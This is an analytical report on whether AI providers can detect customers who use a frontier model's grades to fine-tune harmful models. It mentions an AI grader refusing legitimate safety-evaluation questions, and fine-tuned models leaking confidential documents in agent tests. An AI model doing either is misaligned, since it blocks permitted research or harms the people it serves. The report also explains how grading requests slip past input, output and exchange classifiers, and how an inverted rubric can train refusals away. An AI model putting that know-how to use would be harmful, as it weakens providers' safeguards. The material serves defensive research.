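The easiest features to detect are therefore the least useful. Anthropic named very high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive structure among the hallmarks of distillation, but it was describing traffic from hundreds of coordinated accounts, where these features are more informative than in a single customer's traffic.

| Feature of grading for training | Basis | Legitimate traffic that shares it |
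|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Published runs | Most automated business use |
| Short or structured replies | Published runs, with exceptions | Classification, extraction and other grading |
| High volume | Published runs, though some are small | Product monitoring, data filtering |
| Several answers to each question | Published runs | Repeated product tests, comparisons between models |
| Repeated bursts | Published runs; a regular rhythm is inferred | Scheduled tests |
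| Answers that change gradually | Published for length, otherwise inferred | Tests of a model during development |
| New criteria that separate the answers | One published run | Probably little |

Several answers to each question should be stronger evidence of training when the pattern continues across thousands of questions. A product team might generate five answers to each test question, but it would usually reuse the same questions. A trainer needs a large supply of questions and eight or more new answers each time a question comes up.

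The most informative feature is probably whether the scores affect later answers. They don't in an evaluation, but in training the model shifts towards whatever the grader rewarded. If the grader gives higher scores to more detailed answers, for example, later answers should become more detailed and their scores should rise. To detect this trend, the provider has to compare requests over time and see enough of the traffic to distinguish the trend from ordinary variation between questions.

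Evaluation can also show answers improving over time when developers test a model at several points during its training. *RubricEM* tested five versions of its training at six points each, using the same 100 questions per benchmark. A provider would see that improvement in six jumps on the same questions, whereas grading for training would show hundreds of small changes across a much larger set. A product team that releases a new version every few weeks should also produce occasional jumps.

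This test would fail for two kinds of customer. Someone who collects judgments once for a local reward model leaves no trend to find, because the answers can all exist before the first request. This is data labelling, and it looks that way to the provider. A customer with permission to train shows the same trend as someone training a harmful model. The provider can't tell these two apart by the form of the traffic, so it has to look at the content of the questions, answers and criteria, and at who the customer is.

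## Checking a single grading request for hazardous content

A provider can check a single grading request at three points. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to label text as acceptable or not, examines the customer's input. The main model may then decline to answer. Another classifier can examine the reply as the model writes it.

These checks work best against customers who ask for dangerous information. A request for a grade looks different at each point.

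| Check | Customer asks for dangerous information | Customer asks for a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Receives a question, sometimes disguised | Receives a question, a possibly hazardous answer and the criteria |
| Model's own decision | Whether to write the answer | Whether to judge an answer that already exists |
| Output classifier | Receives the dangerous answer | Often receives one digit or letter |

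### Classifiers on the input

The customer supplies the answer as well as the question, so an input classifier has more hazardous text to work with than usual. This should make a dangerous topic easier to spot, though perhaps not early in a run, when the model being trained may still refuse or answer badly.

The classifiers on Anthropic's newer models can decline a request before the model has written anything. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the policy areas they cover. The "bio" category includes dangerous laboratory methods, "cyber" includes malware, and "frontier_llm" covers help with developing competing AI models. Harmless work can trigger any of the three. Anthropic charges customers for early refusals in the biology and competing-models categories, where it measures few false positives, but not in the cyber category. This suggests that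 the classifiers wrongly refuse more security work than biology work.

The competing-models category comes closest to covering grading for training, but a request to score an answer needn't mention what the score is for.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared input classifiers in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using a benchmark called BELLS. They tested five specialised products, along with general-purpose models that they simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. BELLS has 990 plain prompts, which are harmless, borderline or harmful and cover 11 kinds of harm, and more than 5,000 prompts that use jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards.

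The general-purpose models did better overall than the specialised products. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful prompts, with or without a jailbreak, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. All six general-purpose models flagged every plain harmful question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. Two of the specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, flagged none of these questions, because they mostly recognise the patterns of known jailbreaks.

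The models in that test are now old, and Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the classifiers that providers run internally. BELLS also consists of prompts that ask for something directly, not requests to grade an answer. A classifier that flags a dangerous question would probably flag the same question inside a grading request, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many harmless grading requests the classifier would also flag.

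Putting hazardous text inside a routine task can also mislead a classifier. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for models that label answers as safe or unsafe, describes a request to translate harmful text. One safety judge, MD-Judge, labelled the translation unsafe, but another, YuFeng-XGuard, labelled it safe even though it preserved the harmful content. Grading is also a routine task, so it may cause similar mistakes. Adding more judges might not help much, because *Jev-as-a-Reward* found that safety judges share a blind spot.

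### Whether the grader refuses

If a request gets past the input classifier, the model can still refuse it. But a grader that replies only with a score, such as "4", writes nothing dangerous, so the usual reason for refusing is weaker.

Models also sometimes answer prompts that they classify as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify harmful prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A model that answers such a prompt may well also grade someone else's answer to it.

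A limited literature search found no study designed to test whether frontier models refuse to grade towards a harmful goal. The available evidence comes from researchers who used a grader for another purpose and found that it sometimes refused.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to grade answers from six models they were comparing in Portuguese. The test included six questions about safety, and Claude refused to score the answers to two of them, whatever the answers contained, so the question alone seems to have been enough to trigger a refusal. The researchers then found the same problem in all eight of their project's earlier reports on this test. They had missed it because their program averaged the remaining scores.

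Menezes and colleagues attribute these refusals to a safety layer in Anthropic's API. They may be right, but it is hard to be sure, because a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself return the same status, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*. A separate field identifies the classifier. Either way, the refusals stopped researchers from checking whether a model was safe.

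The closest study to a direct test, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to answer harmful requests when they were written in a particular style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reward, with instructions to rate how fully each answer fulfilled the request, regardless of whether anyone should have answered it.

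Each of the 60 training steps included 256 answers to harmful requests that the program rewarded for complying, for a total of 15,360. The researchers tested the model on new harmful requests in the same style. It gave harmful answers to 8% of them before training and 82% afterwards.

This was safety research that Anthropic supported, not misuse, and the researchers weren't trying to measure refusals. Still, a commercial model supplied the reward for training that removed refusals, and any refusals to grade were too rare to stop the training from working.

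Khursheed and colleagues had some requests blocked when they used the same model to grade their final tests. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score the blocked answers instead, and the results barely changed, so the blocks hardly hindered them. Sonnet 4.6 is older than the models on Anthropic's refusals page, and those newer models may refuse more often.

A customer whose grading request is blocked may still get a score. Anthropic offers a setting that automatically retries a declined request on another Claude model. Depending on the category, a less capable model may do the grading, or the request may get no answer.

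### Classifiers on the output

Output classifiers can stop a harmful answer partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says this has been possible since the Claude 4 models. But when a grader's whole reply is one digit, the classifier has almost nothing to examine and no later text to stop.

Even full-length replies are difficult to classify. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) tested two open-weight classifiers, LlamaGuard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on harmful replies obtained with four kinds of jailbreak. When each was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless replies, the classifiers missed between 39% and 90% of the harmful ones, depending on the classifier and the jailbreak.

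Aremu and colleagues also proposed their own method, which fine-tunes the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, shift in a secret direction whenever its reply breaks a policy. This method missed between 34% and 68% of harmful replies. It would probably struggle with a one-token score because it averages the signal over all the tokens in the reply. A classifier that examines only the reply's text would probably struggle too. They didn't test either on grading.

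Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are better suited to short replies. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about CBRN weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for input and output, and attackers could get past the output classifier with replies that made sense only alongside the input. A bare score such as "4" also makes sense only alongside the question and answer being graded.

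*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) addresses this weakness with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the input. In human testing, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a little under half as many per query.

The production version, published in January 2026, works in two stages:

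1. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's activations, screens every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of them to the next stage.
2. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines those exchanges. The system combines its score with the probe's to decide whether to refuse.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this version alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. It flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original constitutional classifiers. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability. No attack got detailed answers to all eight of the testers' dangerous questions.

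An exchange classifier checking a grading request would have the question, the answer and the criteria as context for a reply as short as "4". The probe might also help, because the model's activations reflect the input as well as the reply. But the testers were trying to extract dangerous information, and a grader that returns only a score reveals almost none. The published tests don't cover grading, and whether the system would flag it depends on whether its rules treat judging dangerous information as harmful.

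The false positive rate may also be different for grading requests. The 0.05% figure is for all traffic, and customers who grade hazardous text for good reasons would probably trigger the classifiers much more often. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests at a higher rate than the other classifiers did. Even at 0.05%, a company sending 1.16 million innocent grading requests a month would have 580 of them refused. At GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% on BELLS, it would have 17,400 refused.

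### What the rubric reveals

The criteria are often the most informative part of a grading request, because they describe what counts as a good answer. Suppose a customer sends a dangerous question and three answers. One declines and suggests a safe alternative, one gives some general information, and one answers in full. The customer could ask the grader to score how well each answer refuses, or how fully it complies.

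| Answer | Score for refusing well | Score for complying fully |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests a safe alternative | 5 | 1 |
| Gives some general information | 3 | 3 |
| Answers in full | 1 | 5 |

The questions and answers are identical, and only the criteria differ. If the customer uses the scores directly as rewards, the first rubric trains a model to refuse and the second trains it to comply. The mean is 3 in both cases, so the advantages are +2, 0 and −2 under the first rubric and −2, 0 and +2 under the second. More generally, if $r_i$ is an answer's score for refusing, its score for complying is $r'_i = 6 - r_i$, and

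$$A'_i = r'_i - \bar{r}' = (6 - r_i) - (6 - \bar{r}) = -A_i$$

A classifier could tell these requests apart only if it examined the grading criteria as well as the question and the answers.

But the criteria show only what a score measures, not how the customer will use it. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the training program rewarded compliance with harmful requests written in the chosen style and punished compliance with ordinary harmful requests, so that the model would keep refusing those. Claude graded answers to both kinds of request with the same instructions. To punish an answer, the program put a minus sign in front of its score. Nothing in a grading request showed whether a high score would make that answer more or less likely.

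Rubrics are more informative when the fine-tuning is meant to teach a dangerous skill. A short, general rubric is enough to train a model to stop refusing, but to teach a skill, the grader must distinguish good dangerous answers from mediocre ones. The rubric may then have to list what a correct answer contains, which would make the rubric itself hazardous.

Small groups working in a specialised hazardous field are the trainers most likely to need a frontier grader, and their requests should contain the most for a provider's classifier to detect. Trainers who could rely on the grader's own expertise would be harder to catch, because they could ask which answer is more accurate without saying why, though the answers would still contain hazardous detail.

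### Legitimate reasons to score hazardous answers

A rubric that rewards compliance does not prove bad intent. Safety researchers routinely use such rubrics, because testing whether a jailbreak works requires measuring how fully the model complied.

Two benchmarks from 2024 made this kind of scoring common. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours that researchers try to elicit from models, and StrongREJECT provides forbidden requests and a way to score the answers. Both are still used; Khursheed and colleagues, for example, trained on HarmBench requests and tested on 313 from StrongREJECT.

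StrongREJECT's grading instructions look especially incriminating. The version used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the grader a request and an answer, with instructions to "Pretend you are a malicious actor" and score the answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for the most help possible. The study's grader was a small model fine-tuned from the open-weight Gemma-2B, so the requests need not have gone to a provider.

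Other researchers do send such material to commercial models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used GPT-5-mini, answering only "Yes" or "No", to decide whether models had refused harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to 400 HarmBench behaviours. Rewording the judge's prompt changed the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore have good reason to try several wordings, which could look to a provider like someone testing its filters.

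Anthropic's own safety work also involves grading that rewards detail. To decide whether an attack on the constitutional classifiers had succeeded, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each dangerous question and then count how many criteria each answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The grading requests would contain dangerous questions, detailed answers and criteria that reward detail, so they would look about the same as requests from a harmful training run.

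Content moderation also produces hazardous traffic. A social network might ask a model to label every post that users report, and much of that text could be violent or abusive. The grading criteria usually concern which rule a post breaks, not how useful it would be to a criminal, so moderation should be easier than jailbreak research to distinguish from harmful training.

Judging what the customer wants the model to do with the text, and not just what the text contains, may help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared these approaches on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts, using 17 monitor configurations. In some transcripts, the user split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool result, such as an email.

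A monitor's score is the probability that it rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. On the transcripts with malicious tool results, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99, while monitors that judged the content scored 0.52, barely better than chance. On the split tasks, monitors that judged actions scored 0.95, but every monitor had difficulty identifying when the harm began.

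Grading also involves hazardous text that someone other than the model wrote, so judging the action seems promising here too. It should at least distinguish a request to label a dangerous answer from a request to reward its completeness, but it won't distinguish a jailbreak researcher from someone training a harmful model, because both ask the grader to do the same thing. To tell those two apart, a provider needs to know more about the customer, for example through an approval scheme for researchers.

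### Requests with nothing hazardous in them

Some harmful training would leave no hazardous content for any of these checks to find, because the trait that it rewards looks innocent.

Testing whether a model refuses too little and testing whether it refuses too much both require judging whether its answers are refusals. Developers want models to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a model partly for this purpose, using GPT-5-mini to judge whether each answer to a harmless prompt was a refusal. The final reward on those prompts was the average of that judgment and a helpfulness score from a Skywork reward model.

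Someone who wanted a less cautious model could send very similar requests. If the questions are harmless, the provider sees a customer discouraging unnecessary refusals, which many legitimate developers do. It is uncertain how far such training would weaken refusals of dangerous requests, and developers can use other rewards to preserve those refusals. The provider wouldn't know whether the customer had used such rewards.

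Khursheed and colleagues' experiment also rewarded traits that a hazard classifier probably wouldn't flag. Before teaching models to break their rules, the researchers trained them to follow a written constitution, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking each answer against it. One rule was to prefer six cheeses common in America, such as Monterey Jack, over six European ones. Another was to take America's side on matters of national interest. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheese over a European one and the American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did.

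The preference for cheese is harmless, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. Khursheed and colleagues note that the same method could make a model favour any country. A hidden preference for one country's companies could do harm in a model that advises governments or businesses. Yet a typical grading request used to train that preference might contain a question about which of two computer companies to choose, an answer recommending one of them, and a rule about which to prefer. Only the rule would look odd, and a company training a sales assistant might use a similar rule.

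The rewarded trait also doesn't reliably predict how the model will behave elsewhere. The constitution required the models to avoid harm and be honest. Yet on a test in which AI agents can take harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, two of the three trained models took such actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the original model. The training also included other stages, so the grader's rewards may not have caused the increase. But a provider that had read every criterion would have had little reason to expect it.

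## Recognising grading for training in one customer's usage

A request that looks innocent on its own can be recognisable as part of a distillation campaign when seen alongside many others like it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt, similar to ones it saw in such campaigns, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. The pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

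Stateful detection means looking at many requests together instead of judging each one alone. Even when someone grades from a single account, the provider can compare that account's requests with each other and with those of other customers.

### How a provider could find an unusual account

Providers publish little about how their detectors work, presumably because the details would help the people they want to catch. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists classifiers, rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. CNAS adds that developers and cloud companies screen new customers' identities, watch for suspicious behaviour and search their accumulated logs for abuse. A detector for grading would probably follow four steps:

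1. Sort an account's requests into groups that share a template.
2. Measure each group's volume, repetition and narrowness of topic.
3. Compare the measurements with those of normal customers.
4. Send the outliers to a human reviewer.

Grouping requests is easy when the customer never changes the template, because a program can match the fixed text exactly. If the wording varies, the program can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group requests whose embeddings are close together.

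The best measure of volume is the number of distinct answers. Repetition has two useful measures, the share of requests that use the commonest template and the number of different answers to each question. For narrowness, the provider could borrow a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species. If $p_k$ is the share of an account's requests that concern topic $k$, the effective number of topics is

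$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

A customer whose requests fall evenly across ten topics has $D = 10$. A customer who sends 70% of requests on one topic, 20% on another and 10% on a third has $D = 1/0.54$, or about 1.9.

The comparison with normal customers is harder, because the result depends on which customers count as normal. An account that sends 24,000 requests from one template on one subject may look strange among all API users, but it looks ordinary among companies that score their own chatbots' answers every day. So the provider would first have to find the customers who grade, and then work out which of them are training a model.

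A provider could test whether the answers are shifting towards what the grader rewards by using questions that come up more than once. Let $d_q$ be the change in the average score on question $q$ between its first and last appearance. If there are $n$ such questions, with a mean change of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

measures how far the change exceeds what chance would produce. Values above about 3 are rarely due to chance.

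Suppose a small run has 1,000 questions, the average score rises by half a point on a ten-point scale, and $s = 2$. Then $t$ is about 7.9, so the rise is very unlikely to be noise. If the provider sees only 50 of the questions, $t$ falls to about 1.8, which could easily be noise. Seeing most of a customer's traffic therefore matters more than choosing a better statistic. Even a high $t$ shows only that the answers improved, which also happens when a product team tests successive versions of a chatbot.

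There appears to be no published test of such a detector on real grading traffic. The closest monitoring research mostly concerns AI agents, and it suggests that giving a monitor more history isn't enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that were shown more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it. For a provider, the equivalent would be a running record for each account, with counts and average scores updated as requests arrive.

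In the last step, a human reviewer can read a sample of the requests, check what the criteria reward, and look up what the customer claims to be doing. Reviewers have limited time, so the detector's threshold has to depend partly on how many alarms they can handle.

### From PRADA to Clio and current classifiers

In 2019, before today's chatbots, Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, a defence for image classifiers that looked for patterns across queries. An attacker could copy a classifier by sending it many images, recording its labels and training another model on them. PRADA measured how far each new image was from the most similar earlier image that the classifier had put in the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers made many of their images by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve, and PRADA raised an alarm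 when the distortion passed a threshold. Juuti and colleagues reported that it caught every copying attack then known, with no false positives.

That result is weak evidence about detecting grading. PRADA worked because the attackers' images were artificial, whereas the answers in a grading request are normal language model output. PRADA also relied on legitimate queries having a recognisable distribution. This is plausible for a road-sign classifier, but a frontier model's legitimate customers include people who send thousands of nearly identical requests.

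Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, deals with this variety by summarising what customers do. A language model describes each conversation, leaving out private details. A program groups similar descriptions, and the model then titles each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio discards groups that contain too few users, so that analysts see broad patterns instead of one person's conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had revealed a network of accounts using similarly structured prompts to generate spam for search engines, although the individual conversations had not obviously broken any rules.

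Clio could presumably produce a group such as "scores chemistry answers for completeness", so an investigator would know where to look. But its privacy protections limit its ability to find one customer. A run from a single account might have too few users to form its own group, and would then either disappear or end up in a larger group with legitimate graders. Anthropic said it also used Clio for safety investigations on some API traffic, with the results restricted to authorised staff, but excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to keep their data.

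By February 2026, Anthropic had also built several classifiers and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting systems to detect distillation patterns in API traffic. In its post, Anthropic mentions detecting attempts to make Claude write out reasoning that could serve as training data, but it doesn't mention a classifier for grading or give error rates for any of these systems. The post also contains the public case closest to grading for harmful fine-tuning.

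### What Anthropic found in DeepSeek's traffic

Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, and they fall into three kinds. In the first, DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning on a variety of tasks, sometimes by showing it a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. In the second, Claude wrote alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, to make them safe under Chinese censorship. In the third, Claude graded against rubrics, which Anthropic says made it function as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

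The traffic came from several accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was dividing requests among the accounts (load balancing) to get more of them through, make the service more reliable and avoid detection. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Some of this is direct observation and some is inference.

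| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Over 150,000 exchanges, some of them rubric grading | Anthropic's records of its own traffic |
| Coordinated timing, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Anthropic's records of its own traffic |
| DeepSeek divided the load partly to avoid detection | Inference from those patterns |
| DeepSeek researchers controlled the accounts | Inference from metadata, which Anthropic makes with high confidence |
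| Claude's scores served as rewards in training | Inference, because any training happened on DeepSeek's machines |

The last inference matters most here, and the post doesn't explain how Anthropic reached it. Rubric grading has other uses, and DeepSeek might have been comparing versions of a model or filtering training data. Anthropic may have seen answers improve over time or found a rubric that mentioned training, but it hasn't published any such evidence.

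Anthropic doesn't report how many of the exchanges were grading, how many accounts DeepSeek used or how long the campaign lasted. If all 150,000 exchanges had been single scores, they would have been enough for about six runs of 24,000 scores, or less than a quarter of a run that needs 640,000. A company of DeepSeek's size could easily use more than 150,000 scores in one run. The grading might therefore have been a trial, a small part of a larger training effort, or a one-off collection of judgments for a local reward model. Anthropic may also have missed some of the traffic.

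DeepSeek's campaign was also the smallest of the three in the post. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, so DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the total. T-Tech's main model handles 150,000 requests in just under an hour, which is roughly the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign. Volume alone would not have made DeepSeek stand out among large business customers, so the coordination between accounts was probably important to finding it.

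All of this is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of its attributions, but it doesn't specify which, and outsiders can't check the traffic. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and it argues in the post that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the account false. Later accusations have had the same weakness. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked parts of a distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI without offering hard evidence.

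The case is good evidence that a provider can notice a frontier model grading for someone else's training, but weaker evidence about harmful fine-tuning. Anthropic describes DeepSeek's aim as acquiring capabilities, and its safety concern is that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It doesn't claim that the rubrics rewarded dangerous answers. A harmful rubric might be easier to notice than a commercial one because it could contain hazardous text. But an individual with one account and one payment card would not produce synchronised traffic or shared payment methods, so the provider would have to rely on the requests themselves.

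### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI raised similar concerns eleven days before Anthropic's post. The Italian news agency AGI reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that the company sent a letter on 12 February 2026 to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, updating an assessment from March 2025. The letter describes attempts to get around access restrictions through accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and code that DeepSeek employees wrote to collect outputs automatically.

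The letter may also be the clearest public sign that a provider looks specifically for grading. The news site Semafor reported on a briefing by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says the process described in the letter includes machine learning and human review to identify users who are "scoring the models' responses", trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data. Semafor calls all three warning signs of distillation.

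That wording is Semafor's paraphrase, and it is ambiguous. It could mean that users have OpenAI's models score another model's answers, which is the kind of grading this section is about. But its literal meaning is that users score the answers of OpenAI's own models, perhaps to select the best ones for imitation. A detector for one practice would not necessarily catch the other.

The letter's wording, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, makes the first reading plausible. OpenAI wrote that Chinese actors had moved beyond extracting reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". Preference optimisation trains a model on judgments about which answers are better, so such a pipeline needs a source of those judgments. But the phrase describes what the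 trainers do, and OpenAI could have inferred that without being able to detect the grading reliably.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models* reports that distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite OpenAI's attempts to crack down on it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a provider has 500,000 accounts, 25 of which use its model to grade for harmful fine-tuning. A detector that catches 80% of those 25 and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 20 of them, along with about 500 legitimate accounts. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be grading for harmful fine-tuning.

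The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are misusers, $c$ the share of misusers that the detector catches and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps the 25 misusers and the 80% catch rate, and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
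|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 0.004% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

For half of its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in 25,000 legitimate accounts. Catching more misusers would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 25 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right.

Research on monitoring usually uses much higher false positive rates. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks. They measure how much misuse a monitor catches when it may flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, a provider with 500,000 accounts would have about 50,000 false alarms. The comparison is loose because their monitors judge single conversations rather than whole accounts, but a good score on such a benchmark doesn't mean that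 a provider could use the monitor to close accounts.

The figure of 25 misusers is an assumption, since no case is publicly known. If there were 250, precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise to 29%. If there were none, every alarm would be false, and the provider might take a long time to realise it.

A detector with low precision can still be useful, because an alarm can lead to a second check instead of a ban. A reviewer would find one misuser in every 26 flagged accounts, compared with one in 20,000 accounts picked at random. If each review takes half an hour, checking all 520 flagged accounts takes 260 hours, which a large provider has the staff to do. Suppose the reviewers confirm 18 of the 20 misusers and wrongly confirm 5% of the 500 legitimate customers. Of the 43 accounts they confirm, 42% would be real cases.

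This calculation depends on the reviewers noticing things the detector missed. If they look only at the same templates and scores, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Who the false alarms would affect

The false alarms would fall mostly on customers who use the model for grading, since the detector would rarely flag someone who uses it to write emails. If 5,000 of the 500,000 accounts did a lot of grading and all 500 false alarms came from them, the detector would wrongly flag one in ten of these customers, even though its overall false positive rate was 0.1%. A provider should therefore judge the detector by its false positive rate among customers who grade.

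Toner warned the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that many of the measures companies might take against distillation and other misuse would probably also flag legitimate activity and create barriers to normal commercial use. Companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use, and in her judgment their monitoring has had mixed success so far.

Her warning applies especially to grading. Safety researchers are the most exposed of the legitimate customers who grade, because both the form and the content of their requests look suspicious. Stopping their work could also make models less safe.

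Toner recommends that efforts against distillation focus on measures that are also useful against other threats, such as helping companies monitor for misuse. For grading, that could mean looking first for hazardous rubrics and then for signs of training. This order would spare most product teams from scrutiny, but not the safety researchers. It would also miss harmful training whose questions and criteria look innocent.

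### Auditors with more evidence still miss attacks

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can see far more than one that only supplies grades, and detection results from hosted fine-tuning give some idea of how difficult the problem is. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate models that customers might fine-tune through a provider's service. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

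The researchers tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, with 20 independent audits of each. They chose attacks whose training examples look harmless individually. One taught a model to answer harmful requests only in a cipher. In a successful audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to send a harmful question to the original and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model answered the question, while the original gave a confused reply.

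| What the agent could do | Caught with no false positives | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Both, and run safety tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was therefore 56.2%, or 90 of 160 audits of harmful models. If a detector achieved the same rates on the 500,000 accounts in the earlier example, it would find 14 of the 25 misusers and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

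A provider whose model only grades can't question the trained model, so it is closer to the position of the agent when it had only the training data and caught fewer than a quarter of the harmful cases. A detector for grading might do better, because Egler and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that are hard to find in the data, while a trainer who needs a frontier grader often has to tell it what to reward. The provider can also watch the answers change over the course of a run. But the study is a reason to doubt that grading traffic alone would give a reliable verdict.

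The last row of the table also shows how sensitive such figures are to the number of false alarms allowed. The same agent with the same tools caught 56.2% with one false alarm allowed in 100 audits, but only 6.2% with none. A single harmless audit with a high risk score can cause a drop like that.

A provider would have to run much larger tests to establish the false positive rates it needs. By a common statistical rule, if a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ legitimate cases, its false positive rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a provider would have to run the detector on 30,000 accounts known to be legitimate without one false alarm. The tests would also need to include harmless cases that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Egler and colleagues included training data in Kashmiri and deliberately insecure code for teaching, and a test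 of a grading detector would need to include many evaluators and safety researchers.

The researchers couldn't use Claude Opus 4 as the agent because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with ciphers and with material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that wants a model to review suspicious grading traffic would need a version that is allowed to read it.

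### Deleted records and requests through cloud companies

Stateful detection needs a record of past traffic, which providers often promise to delete. OpenAI's standard practice has been to keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and to let approved customers opt for no retention. Thirty days is enough to cover many training runs, including the 20-day *RubricEM* run. But a provider that kept only a week of traffic would hold at most about a third of such a run at any time, and the change in scores over that week might be too small to notice. A trainer who returned for new judgments every few months would look like a new case each time.

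The provider could keep measurements after deleting the text of the requests. For each account, it might store the number of distinct answers, a code that identifies the template and each week's average score. These take little space and reveal much less about the customer than the requests do. They would be enough to show a rising score, but a reviewer who received an alarm months later could not tell harmful training from any other kind without the questions and criteria. Some customers' contracts may forbid the provider from keeping even these measurements.

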